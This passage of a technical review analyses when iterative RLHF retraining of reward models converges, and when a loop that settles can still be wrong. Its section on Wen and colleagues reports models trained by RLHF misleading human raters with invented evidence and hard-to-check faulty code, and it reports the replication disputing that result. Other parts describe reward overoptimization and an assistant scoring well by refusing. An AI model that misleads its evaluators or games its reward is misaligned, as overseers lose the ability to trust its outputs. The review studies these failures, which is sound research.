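The permitted sensitivity doubles if half the data come from outside and rises tenfold if 90% do. A developer could arrange this by mixing a fixed set of old comparisons into every round and weighting them to keep their share constant. Simple pooling doesn't keep it constant, because the original comparisons become a smaller part of the total each round. But with more outside data, fewer labels describe the current policy. If εL/γ were 20, more than 95% of the data would have to come from outside, leaving little to correct new errors.

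The outside source may drift, for example as users bring new topics, and this moves the stable point. Lee and Zrnic show that retraining can follow the moving point. The total excess loss relative to that point grows with the total distance the point travels.

### Neural networks

A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, but most common losses are convex in its predictions. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, use this to prove convergence without convexity in the parameters. They measure how much the data change when the predictions change, and retraining shrinks the distance between two models' predictions if

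√(Cε) · M/γ < 1.

Here γ is the strong convexity of the loss in the predictions, and M is the largest gradient with respect to a prediction. C limits how much less weight the new data can give to a difference between models than the original data did. ε is now the largest ratio of the chi-squared divergence between two induced distributions to the average squared difference between the models' predictions. The result applies directly if the model class contains every weighted average of two of its models. Otherwise, retraining with squared error provably converges to the neighborhood of a stable model under a condition twice as strict. The neighborhood is smaller when the network can represent the best predictor more accurately.

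Using the chi-squared divergence makes this requirement stronger than the previous one. Mofakhami and colleagues show that if earth mover's distance is used instead, retraining can alternate between two models forever. A KL-regularized language model formally meets the requirement because its optimized policy can produce exactly the same responses as the reference policy, and bounded rewards keep all the constants finite.

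The constants make the condition hard to meet. Consider again a change in B's score from 1 to 2. B appears so rarely under the reference policy that this changes the predicted leads very little on average, but it can greatly change the optimized policy. For the resulting pairs, ε must be at least about 8 at β = 1 and about 59,000 at β = 0.25. If rewards span a range R, C may also grow as fast as exp(R/β) for each response. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the left side of the condition is above 10 even at β = 1.

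Mofakhami and colleagues tested their theory on a credit-scoring task, using a network with six hidden units and simulated applicants who changed some of their features when they were likely to be rejected. Retraining settled in the cases where the theory predicted it would. This supports the theorem in an example where its constants are moderate, but the simulated applicants responded far more smoothly than a strongly optimized language model would.

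### When use of the policy changes people

Widespread use of a chatbot could change the questions people ask and the answers they like. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study policies that change both the rewards and the way an environment moves from one state to the next. Their retraining method repeatedly finds the best policy for the latest environment, with a penalty on the squared frequencies with which the policy visits each state and takes each action. It converges if the weight λ of that penalty satisfies

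λ > 12 · S^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5S · ε_p)/(1 − g)⁴.

S is the number of states, g is the discount factor applied to future rewards, and ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions. With 10 states, g = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and transitions that never change, the threshold is about 76,000. A penalty that large would overwhelm rewards of around 1. For a language model, S is enormous if each partial text counts as a state. Treating a whole response to a single prompt as one action, with no future rewards, reduces the formula to 24ε_r. This threshold is far more manageable, but the simplification leaves out longer conversations.

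A stable policy can again be worse than an optimal one. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, a policy chooses action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. The rewards are ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. Always choosing b is stable and earns ½ per step. Choosing a with probability ¼ earns ½ + ε/8 per step, because occasionally choosing a raises the reward for b.

Later work has changed several of these assumptions:

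- Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, replace the number of states with the number of features, assuming that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. A reward that is linear in a frozen embedding fits this assumption, but there is no obvious reason why changes in users' behavior would. With finite data, the theorem also requires the samples to cover the relevant behavior.
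- Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, let the environment depend on its own past as well as on the policy. Users who adapt slowly to a new model are a natural example. One remedy is to keep the same policy in use for several rounds before retraining. Combining samples from those rounds made convergence significantly faster in their simulations.
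- Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give the first polynomial-time method that converges to an optimal policy instead of a merely stable one. It estimates the effect of the policy on its environment by trying slightly altered policies, and it still requires regularization strong enough to dominate the environment's response. For a chatbot, each trial would require putting another version into use and collecting new judgments.

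Guaranteeing a stable outcome requires some restriction on how the environment responds to the policy. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that without one, a deterministic stable policy may not exist. Even allowing mixtures of policies does not guarantee convergence to a globally stable solution.

### Taking the loop into account during training

Ordinary retraining ignores how changing the reward model will change the next dataset. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) includes this effect in the training objective. It describes online RLHF as the bilevel problem of choosing the reward model with the lowest loss on comparisons from the policy that is optimal for that same reward model. This objective is the performative risk under another name, so the method aims for an optimal model rather than a stable one.

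Solving the problem directly would require differentiating through the policy's entire training. Ding and colleagues avoid this with the identity behind DPO, in which β · log(π/π_ref) acts as the reward, so one set of parameters describes both the reward model and the policy. The gradient is then the usual DPO gradient on new comparisons plus a second term that accounts for the policy's effect on which pairs appear. This second term raises the probability of pairs whose verdicts the policy's implied reward predicts well. In the coin example, the first term alone would lead to 0.25, and both together would lead to 0.333. Verdicts are easy to predict when one response is much worse than the other, so a lower performative risk doesn't by itself mean that the policy writes better responses.

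Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, analyze when this objective is well behaved. They assume that the logarithm of each response's probability is linear in the parameters, up to normalization, with features of length at most 1. If B now stands for the distance of the parameters from their starting point, they can guarantee a single, well-defined maximum only in the region where

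βB < 0.174.

Within that region, the implied rewards of two responses differ by at most 2βB, or about 0.35. The guarantee therefore covers only policies whose implied rewards never give one response more than about a 59% chance of being preferred over another.

Wu and colleagues extend the region by adding a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the new policy's. With a large enough weight, the penalized objective has a single maximum in any chosen bounded region, and training converges to it. The penalty also moves the maximum, so a developer gives up some accuracy to get an easier optimization problem.

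A language model comes closest to the linear assumption if training changes only its last layer. The theorem also requires every change in the parameters to have a measurable effect on the policy. A standard last layer fails this requirement, because adding the same vector to every token's weights leaves all probabilities unchanged. Fixing one token's weights would remove that redundancy, but other changes to the weights could still have very small effects.

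Wu and colleagues tested the last-layer version on three language models. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The table gives the results for the penalty weight with the most wins:

| Model | SAIL: win / loss | SAIL with the added penalty: win / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 1% / 93% | 4% / 86% |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion | 16% / 40% | 23% / 43% |
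| LLaMA-3, 8 billion | 5% / 69% | 13% / 59% |

The penalty increased wins for all three models, though for Phi-3 it also slightly increased losses by reducing ties. These results compare final answers. A more direct test of convergence would start several runs from different reward models and measure whether their policies became more alike with each round of new labels.

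## If the loop settles, is the reward model right?

Several runs of the loop could settle on the same reward model, and it could still be wrong. Performative stability only means that refitting the reward model to the policy's own responses doesn't change it. Whether its scores match the true reward depends on what the model can represent, which responses people compare, and whether their judgments stay the same.

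### When one reward model fits every comparison

As explained above, retraining finds the true reward in one round under ideal conditions: fixed judgments that the reward model can represent exactly, unlimited comparisons, and a policy that gives every response some probability. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* contains a short argument for why shifts in the data are then harmless. Applied to comparisons, it runs as follows:

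1. Take one pair of responses. If people prefer the first with probability p and the reward model predicts a lead of m, the expected loss is −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m). This is lowest when σ(m) = p.
2. The average loss is a weighted sum of these terms over all pairs. The policy affects only the weights.
3. The true reward gives σ(m) = p for every pair, so it minimizes every term at once. No choice of positive weights can change that.

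The true reward is therefore stable however strongly the policy responds to it.

The reward model that the loop settles on need not be performatively optimal. In the invented example at β = 0.25, a reward model that scores B at −0.5 instead of its true −1 has a slightly lower loss on its own data than one that scores B correctly does on its own. This is because its policy writes B about seven times as often, and verdicts on B are easy to predict.

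### When no single score fits

The argument breaks down at step 3 if no reward model matches every pair. The best fit then trades errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the policy's weights determine the trade. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, work out what the best Bradley-Terry fit gets right. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to one response's score to zero gives

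average of P(y preferred to y′) = average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

where both averages are over responses y′ from the policy. The fitted reward model correctly predicts how often each response wins against the policy as a whole, but it can be wrong about every individual pair. If it is wrong about any pair, Munos and colleagues prove, some other policy that writes the same responses with different frequencies would lead to a different best fit.

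They also show how such preferences can arise from sensible people. Three people rank three responses as X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X and Z > X > Y. Each person is consistent, but two thirds of them prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. Applying the condition above to this example gives the following best fits:

| Policy's shares of X, Y and Z | Scores of X, Y and Z | Predicted preference for Y over Z (true value 67%) |
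|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0, 0, 0 | 50% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0, −0.48, 0.48 | 28% |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.48, 0, −0.48 | 62% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | −0.48, 0.48, 0 | 62% |

When the policy mostly produces X, the reward model mainly learns that Z beats X and X beats Y. It therefore ranks Z above Y, which is wrong.

If the reference policy writes the three responses equally often, the only stable reward model gives them equal scores. It predicts that people will split evenly on every pair, but they split two to one. Retraining reaches this model when β = 1 but moves away from it when β = 0.25. In the latter case, a policy that starts at 80% X goes to 86% Z, then 84% Y, then 81% X, and the loop never settles.

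A preference model avoids this problem by taking both responses as input and predicting the verdict directly. The best prediction for a pair is the true probability that the first response wins, whichever policy produced the pair, so the pointwise argument applies again. Munos and colleagues therefore expect a preference model to depend much less on the policy that generated its data, so developers could keep it between rounds and add to it. They acknowledge that the dependence returns with finite data or an imperfect model, because predictions are better where there are more comparisons. A preference model doesn't provide scores to maximize, so they train the policy towards a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average. In the example, that policy writes X, Y and Z equally often. In their summarization experiment, a language model judged summaries from the best policy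 trained this way better than those from an ordinary RLHF policy 60% of the time, but this doesn't test how much preference models or reward models depend on the policy that generated their data.

### Reward models that are too simple

Misspecification can also come from the reward model's limits. Suppose people's ratings depend only on length and equal −½(l − 2)², where l is a response's length relative to the reference policy's average. Under the reference policy, l is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model can learn only a straight line with slope k. Optimizing against it moves the average length to k/β, and the best-fitting slope there is

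2 − k/β.

With β = 2, retraining gives slopes of 2, 1, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, approaching 4/3. The average length settles at 2/3, the same as with a perfect reward model. For this policy, the stable reward model's slope is a good guide, but the model still predicts that longer is always better. If the developer then lowers β to 0.5 without collecting new ratings, the average length jumps to 2.7, past the best length of 2. With a perfect reward model, it would have moved to 1.3.

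Results can be worse in simulations, such as the two in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026). The first represents a response by 50 numbers, only three of which affect its true value. The true value has a sharp peak, while the reward model is linear. With ordinary retraining, the policy increasingly used the 47 irrelevant numbers to raise its score, and the true value of its responses fell. In the second simulation, which used a small neural network as the reward model, the policy first improved and then drifted away from the best response. The drift was especially likely when the network was too small to represent the true values, and a larger network could substantially improve the result.

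Their remedy takes into account how the policy's responses will affect the next reward model. In the simulations, it subtracts from each response's reward an amount proportional to

(score − true value) · ‖gradient of the score‖²,

which penalizes overrated responses and favours underrated ones. The policies then came close to the best response. This version requires the true values, which a developer doesn't have, so Gauthier and colleagues also estimate the error from the change between successive reward models. They tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter language model, with another language model in place of human judges. Leaving out ties, the version with access to the simulated judge's preferences beat ordinary retraining 63% of the time, and the estimated version did so 55% of the time. This comparison doesn't show whether ordinary retraining had settled on a bad reward model.

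### Errors that fresh samples rarely correct

Even a reward model that could represent the true reward can keep an error if the policy stops generating the responses that would reveal it. In a made-up example, the reference policy generates response G 1% of the time. G has a true reward of 1, but the reward model gives it a score of −2. All other responses have a true reward and a score of 0.

At β = 0.25, the 3-point error reduces G's odds by a factor of exp(3/0.25) = exp(12), or about 160,000. G would make up 36% of the policy's responses with a perfect reward model, but it makes up 0.0003% with this one, or about one in 300,000. If people compared 10,000 new responses in every round, G would appear about once in 30 rounds. In the meantime, the new data would contain no evidence that G's score is wrong.

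Overrated responses such as B appear often enough for people to catch the mistake, so repeated retraining tends to correct overestimates but leave underestimates in place. The loop can therefore settle on a policy whose common responses all have accurate scores, while a much better but underrated response goes unused.

Tests on the policy's current responses would not reveal this. The reward model predicts that people will prefer G to another response 12% of the time, but they would actually prefer it 73% of the time. So few current pairs include G that the expected calibration error is only about 0.000004. Members of an ensemble might score G differently, but a developer who measures disagreement only on the policy's responses would almost never see this, and penalizing uncertainty would make G even rarer.

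The error is much easier to find among the reference policy's responses, where about 20 of every 1,000 random pairs include G. Continuing to label some of these responses, or keeping the original comparisons in the training data, would probably correct it. Neither method helps with good responses that the reference policy also hardly ever writes.

With unlimited data, G's error would disappear in one round, because G's probability is small but not zero. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* describes a similar gap between theory and practice for linear models. Refitting on unlimited data requires only a unique best fit. The proof for learning from one sample at a time also requires the data to vary by at least a fixed minimum in every direction, and the guaranteed progress per sample is proportional to that minimum. If G were the only response to vary in some direction, that minimum would be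 on the order of a few millionths.

Samples can also be misleading when predictions change outcomes. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) analyzes a worst case in which a model's predictions come true in the sample but are false in the wider population.

### When the reward model changes people's judgments

People who use a chatbot every day may come to like its style, or tire of it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* models such feedback by assuming that the average rating of a response y is

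a · s(y) + κ · f(y),

where f is the score from the reward model in use and κ is the strength of the feedback. The stable signal s doesn't depend on the reward model. It might be the response's intrinsic quality, and a is its strength.

Suppose that refitting minimizes the squared error plus λ times the squared score. The pointwise argument still works, because how often a response appears doesn't affect its best score, and it gives

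f_new = (a · s + κ · f_old)/(1 + λ).

If κ is between −(1 + λ) and 1 + λ, the scores converge to a · s/(1 + λ − κ). Otherwise they don't converge, unless they start at that value.

If a = 0.5 and κ = 1.2, the reward model influences ratings more than quality does. Starting from zero, the first four scores without a penalty are 0.5, 1.1, 1.82 and 2.68 times s, and they grow without limit. With a penalty of λ = 1, they are 0.25, 0.40, 0.49 and 0.54 times s, and they settle at 0.625 times s.

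The settled reward model ranks responses correctly, because its scores are proportional to s. The scale matters less, since multiplying every score by 0.625 has the same effect on the optimized policy as raising β by 60%. But the scores don't match the ratings, because by then people rate each response at 1.25 times s (0.5 + 1.2 × 0.625), which is twice its score.

Without the penalty, exactly one reward model gives scores that match the ratings its use produces. Its scores are −2.5 · s, and the ratings are (0.5 − 3) · s = −2.5 · s. This model agrees perfectly with people's current ratings, but it ranks responses in reverse order of quality. Retraining leaves it unchanged but moves any other starting model away from it, so the loop is unlikely to end there. Still, it would do better on a calibration test than the penalized model, which ranks responses correctly.

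A developer could in principle measure the feedback from three successive reward models. In the penalized example, the scores rise by 0.25 and then by 0.15. The second rise is 0.6 times the first, and multiplying 0.6 by 1 + λ gives κ = 1.2. This works only if the samples are very large and neither s nor κ changes between rounds.

The ranking is also safe only if κ is the same for every response. Suppose people like a flattering answer more as they see more of it, so its κ is 1.2, while an accurate answer has a κ of 0. Their stable components, a · s, are 0.5 and 0.8. With λ = 1, the flattering answer settles at 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the accurate one at 0.8/2 = 0.4, so the worse answer ranks higher. The loop converges in this case only if |κ| is below 1 + λ for every response, but no value of λ guarantees the right order if κ is unknown.

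The unpenalized formula also holds for Bradley-Terry comparisons if the log-odds of each verdict depend on the scores in the same linear way. That assumption is questionable for RLHF because, if familiarity changes people's tastes, the feedback depends on how often they see a response, and that frequency grows exponentially with the response's score divided by β.

### Evidence that RLHF misleads raters

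People's judgments can also be wrong without changing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then asked 35 people to check the answers within three minutes each, and 10 programming students to check the programs within ten. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, but correctness barely improved. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs:

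| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correctness, the models misled people far less often.

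These results don't show that people's preferences changed. The raters might have judged any given answer the same way before and after training, in which case κ would be zero and RLHF would only have produced more answers of the kind they misjudge. A loop with such raters could satisfy all the ideal conditions, learn exactly what people approve of, and still reward false answers.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems with the experiment. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to find the right answer. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward only how convincing an answer sounded. The code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

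When the training was repeated with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. With the shortened passages restored and the newer model kept, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall, so the shortening alone doesn't explain the original result. The original figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary RLHF and are more relevant to tasks where neither the reward model nor the raters can properly check an answer. The replication covered only one of the three settings and did not include the human study.

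### When preferences and outputs evolve together

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose preferences change. In each round, a generative model produces several candidates, users tend to pick the one they like best, and the model trains on their picks. Users' preferences then move towards the average features of the model's new outputs. There is no separate reward model, but the users' choices follow the same formula as Bradley-Terry comparisons.

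If the model trains only on its own selected outputs, the loop can settle on any single type of output. A type with a large enough head start takes over, and users end up preferring it because they see nothing else. Their choices would then give no sign that anything had gone wrong.

Wei and colleagues tested this with an image generator and simulated users. When the users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds, and cats took over in the same way when users initially preferred cats. Preferences in these runs moved only 1% of the way towards the model's outputs each round, so the runs mostly show outputs shifting to match an almost fixed preference. Changing that rate mainly affected how fast preferences moved and had little effect on the shift in outputs.

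Mixing in outside data can keep the starting preference from determining the outcome. When 90% of each round's training images came from a fixed, balanced dataset, both starting preferences led to nearly balanced outputs. The paper also proves that enough outside data leads to a single outcome from any starting point. But with the settings used in the experiments, the proof applies only if no more than about one image in ten billion comes from the model, so it doesn't explain why the experiments were so stable.

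If the loop settles on a single outcome, that outcome isn't necessarily right, because it depends on which outside data the developer adds. When half of the data came from the balanced dataset and users initially preferred airplanes, the shares of frogs, horses, ships and trucks fell from 10% each to between 5.9% and 7.7%. A dataset chosen to protect those four classes kept them all above 8%, even though it supplied only a third of the training images.

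## What has repeated retraining achieved in experiments and in practice?

The theory guarantees little about repeated retraining for strongly optimized language models, so how well it works is mostly an empirical question. In the most thorough simulation, Wolf and colleagues ran the whole loop for four rounds and varied three of the choices a developer must make.

### Four rounds against a gold model

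Their policy has 410 million parameters, their proxy reward models have 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters stands in for people. Each round has four steps:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public set of requests to a chat assistant.
2. The gold model labels the better response in each pair.
3. The researchers train a new proxy, always starting from the same pretrained checkpoint.
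4. They optimize a policy against it with 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps, they compare proxy and gold scores on 2,000 other instructions.

They used eight random seeds for every setting except one, which had four.

With the best settings, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, and the policy reached a higher gold score at the same KL divergence. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the reference policy. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the reference policy still had positive gold scores at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and under every setting a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

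The plateau has at least two possible explanations. The loop may have been close to a stable reward model, or a 70-million-parameter proxy may have been unable to imitate the gold model any better. Larger proxies consistently led to higher gold scores, which fits the second explanation. But larger proxies also resist overoptimization better within a single round, and four rounds are too few to tell which explanation is right. The experiments tracked scores but did not measure whether successive reward models had stopped changing.

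### What to keep from earlier rounds

The first choice Wolf and colleagues tested was whether to train the proxy on the latest round's comparisons only, on all comparisons so far, or on a fixed-size sample drawn equally from every round. Pooling all comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But it also gave the proxy more data, with 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round instead of 1,000, and Gao and colleagues had already found that more data delays overoptimization. The results for the latest comparisons alone are more informative because those proxies had no more data than the first round's proxy, yet the policies trained against them did not collapse. Evidently it matters which policy wrote the responses, and not just how many comparisons there are.

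If old comparisons are discarded, a reward model can correct a response's score in one round and lose the correction in the next, as happened with response B earlier. The average scores show no such cycle, but they cover 2,000 instructions, so scores on individual prompts could easily cycle without affecting the average noticeably. Pooling old and new comparisons avoids this risk, but the training set then grows every round.

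The researchers also tried combining the proxies from different rounds by taking the mean of their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their parameters into a single model. None of these methods clearly beat using the newest proxy alone when the proxies were small. With larger proxies, the mean and the lowest score did much better and nearly matched pooling the data.

The choice of starting policy had the most dramatic effect. Restarting each round from the reference policy was the most reliable option. Continuing from the previous round's policy was the worst, because a policy that had overoptimized once tended not to recover. After overoptimizing again in the second round, these policies had average gold scores that stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Their outputs had also become less varied, which left later training with less to work with. A compromise sets the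 new starting parameters to

(1 − η) · (previous starting parameters) + η · (previous final parameters),

with η between 0 and 1. This improved steadily on average, particularly with the larger proxy, but it could not rescue the seeds that had overoptimized badly.

Restarting the policy discards the previous round's optimization, so the policy can go only as far as a single round of training takes it. But it also means that the corrected reward model trains a policy that has not already learned to exploit the old reward model. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy writes, so a better reward model helps little once the policy has almost stopped producing good responses.

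### A discrepancy that grows again

Average scores can conceal errors among the highest-scoring responses, which influence training the most. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. They rescaled each set of scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b).

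Here a and a′ are the proxy's scores for two different responses, and b and b′ are gold scores. The similarity function k is 1 when two scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. If the proxy and gold scores have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

In every round, the MMD rose again at high KL divergence, fastest in the first round. According to Wolf and colleagues, the rise begins after the policy has come close to the responses in the proxy's training data, where the proxy most closely resembles the gold model. Further optimization takes the policy past those responses.

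The MMD can miss serious errors because it does not account for which response received which score. Suppose a proxy gives half of the responses a score of 1 and the other half −1, while the gold model does the same with the halves reversed. The two distributions are identical, so the MMD is zero, although the proxy ranks every good response below every bad one. In the experiments, training on only the latest comparisons gave a consistently low MMD in the final round, but pooling comparisons across rounds still led to better gold scores.

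Wolf and colleagues used the lowest score among several proxies as a reward, but did not check any uncertainty estimate for calibration or measure whether the proxies disagreed more where they were wrong. Their results show that retraining makes the scores more accurate on the policy's responses, but its effect on the uncertainty estimates remains untested. The estimates need not improve with the scores, because successive proxies could learn the same mistake from the pooled data, and their disagreement could then shrink faster than their error.

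### Reweighting old comparisons

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to obtain some of the benefit from the old ones. Their method works in stages:

1. Fit a reward model to comparisons of the reference policy's responses, and train a policy against it.
2. Give each old comparison the weight w = [π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] · [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)], where π is the current policy.
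3. Refit the reward model to the weighted comparisons.
4. Train the policy further against the new reward model, with a KL penalty that now measures distance from the policy at the start of this stage.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The weights make the old comparisons resemble a sample from the current policy. People's judgments of a given pair stay the same, so their probabilities cancel out of the ratio and no new labels are needed.

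Reweighting the training pairs matters only if no reward model matches people's preferences on every pair. Ackermann and colleagues show a case where it helps, using a two-dimensional true reward with many peaks and a network with only four hidden units to imitate it. Ordinary training stalled once the policy had left the region where the first reward model was accurate. Reweighting concentrated the network's limited accuracy around the current policy, and after three stages the policy was close to the best possible one.

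For language models, the weights quickly become extreme. In the invented example at β = 0.25, a comparison of B with another response has a weight of about 188, while a comparison of two other responses has a weight of 0.06. Among 10,000 old comparisons, about 20 would include B, and those 20 would make up roughly 86% of the total weight. The effective sample size also falls more than in the case described earlier, because each weight is the product of two responses' ratios.

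Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound that contains this cost. If no weight exceeds W and no single comparison has a loss above C, then with probability at least 1 − δ the refitted reward model's expected loss on the current policy's data exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

4W · R_N + W · C · √(2 log(2/δ)/N),

where N is the number of comparisons and R_N measures how easily the class of reward models can fit random noise. Both terms grow in proportion to W. A tenfold increase in W therefore requires about 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

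In their language-model experiments, the researchers avoided extreme weights by replacing w with

(w/(0.9 + 0.1w))^0.001.

The flattened weight is never more than 1.0023. A comparison that the current policy is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely to produce keeps about 90% of its weight. In the invented example, the comparisons with B would get a weight of 1.002 and the others 0.997. The refitted reward model therefore has nearly the same training objective as the original, and the theorem about unmodified weights has little bearing on it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that flattening the weights brings back some bias.

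The method nevertheless did well. A gold model with 8 billion parameters labeled about 278,000 pairs and then judged how often each policy's responses beat the reference responses in the dataset:

| Task and base model | DPO | Standard reinforcement learning | Reweighting, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
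| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several seeds. The win rate on summaries also rose, from 57.0% to 70.4%, when GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, both labeled the training data and judged the results. Three stages took 653 minutes, only 19% longer than the 549 for standard training, because most of the time goes into generating responses. In a separate run, a fourth and fifth stage raised the win rate from 71.7% to 74.4% and then 74.9%, so the gains were levelling off here as well.

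Much of the gain probably comes from the change in the KL penalty. In an experiment with one seed, standard PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the penalty's reference point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The difference between 67.5% and the two-stage result is smaller than the variation between seeds in the main experiment, so the evidence that reweighting helps comes mainly from the third stage. Choosing a smaller β for standard PPO also helped, but less than the full method did.

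If no old comparison includes B, even perfect weights cannot reveal that people dislike it. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) addresses a related weakness of fixed datasets by changing the labels instead of the weights. In its example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons between the first and second responses, but only one between the first and third. The third response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, fitting the data exactly would give it an infinitely higher score than the first, and strong optimization would choose it.

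In each pass through the data, their method updates the reward model, then moves each label from 0 or 1 towards the model's prediction. If a pair was compared only once, its label loses most of its influence before the model can fit it, while labels on frequently compared pairs keep theirs. This protects against a lucky win by a rare response. But it would also discount a single correct label against B, so it doesn't replace comparing more of the optimized policy's responses.

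### Fresh labels in early systems

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) showed early on that the timing of feedback matters. It trained simulated robots and Atari players with reward models fitted to comparisons of short video clips. The system normally requested new comparisons throughout training, but one test collected the same number of labels only from clips made at the beginning. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and maximizing it could produce bizarre behavior. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they repeated the same rally endlessly. The labels came from the games' true scores, so human error did not cause this behavior.

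In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to a chat assistant at Anthropic. They had found that their reward models became less well calibrated and easier to exploit at high scores, and they attributed this to a lack of comparisons between very good responses. They therefore used the best current policy to collect new comparisons, mixed these with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies about once a week. They deployed several versions of the policy at once because reinforcement learning makes each one's outputs less varied.

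To check that this worked, Bai and colleagues trained one policy with about 44,000 comparisons of responses from their early models. They trained another with the same number of comparisons, split equally between early models, best-of-n sampling and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Because the amount of data was equal, this is stronger evidence that fresh responses help than a comparison in which the dataset also grows. The result agrees with Wolf and colleagues' results for the latest comparisons alone.

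The final reward model, trained on all the data, agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test comparisons from the early models, 70% of those from best-of-n sampling and 67% of those from the weekly policies. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of telling good responses apart. A decline for this reason would be harmless if the predicted probabilities also moved closer to 50%. But the reward model was not well calibrated on the policy's own responses. During reinforcement learning, its predictions did not match crowdworkers' ratings of successive versions of the policy, and Bai and colleagues traced a significant part of the mismatch to distribution shift. Weekly updates improved the policy but did not make the reward model's predictions reliable under further optimization.

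Bai and colleagues also tried a check that needs no new labels. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the score being optimized rose above the other. Larger reward models were more robust. They point out that two reward models trained on similar data can share the same weaknesses, so agreement between them is not conclusive.

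One of the researchers' failures came from the question they asked crowdworkers. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. To collect data on harmful behavior, the researchers had asked crowdworkers to provoke the assistant and choose the *more* harmful of two responses. The conversations therefore tended to get worse as they went on, and they contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request. A policy could score well just by refusing. More labels of this kind would have added little information about good responses, so the researchers trained on a larger share of ordinary requests and planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best response in future.

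Meta used a similar loop for *Llama 2* (2023). In each round, the latest model wrote several answers to every prompt, the best current reward model selected the highest-scoring one, and developers trained the model on these selections. Meta reports that each new batch of human preferences let it train better reward models. This improvement combines the benefits of more data and newer responses, which Bai and colleagues separated in their controlled comparison.

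### Accuracy on the next batch

More recent figures from a live product show how poorly a reward model can do on responses collected after its training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes social chat models that developers improved over many rounds, adding a batch of preference data each time. The researchers tested reward models from different stages on earlier and later batches.

| Test comparisons | Static chats | Interactive chats |
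|---|---|---|
| Later batches that the reward model had not seen | about 55–60% | about 50–55% |
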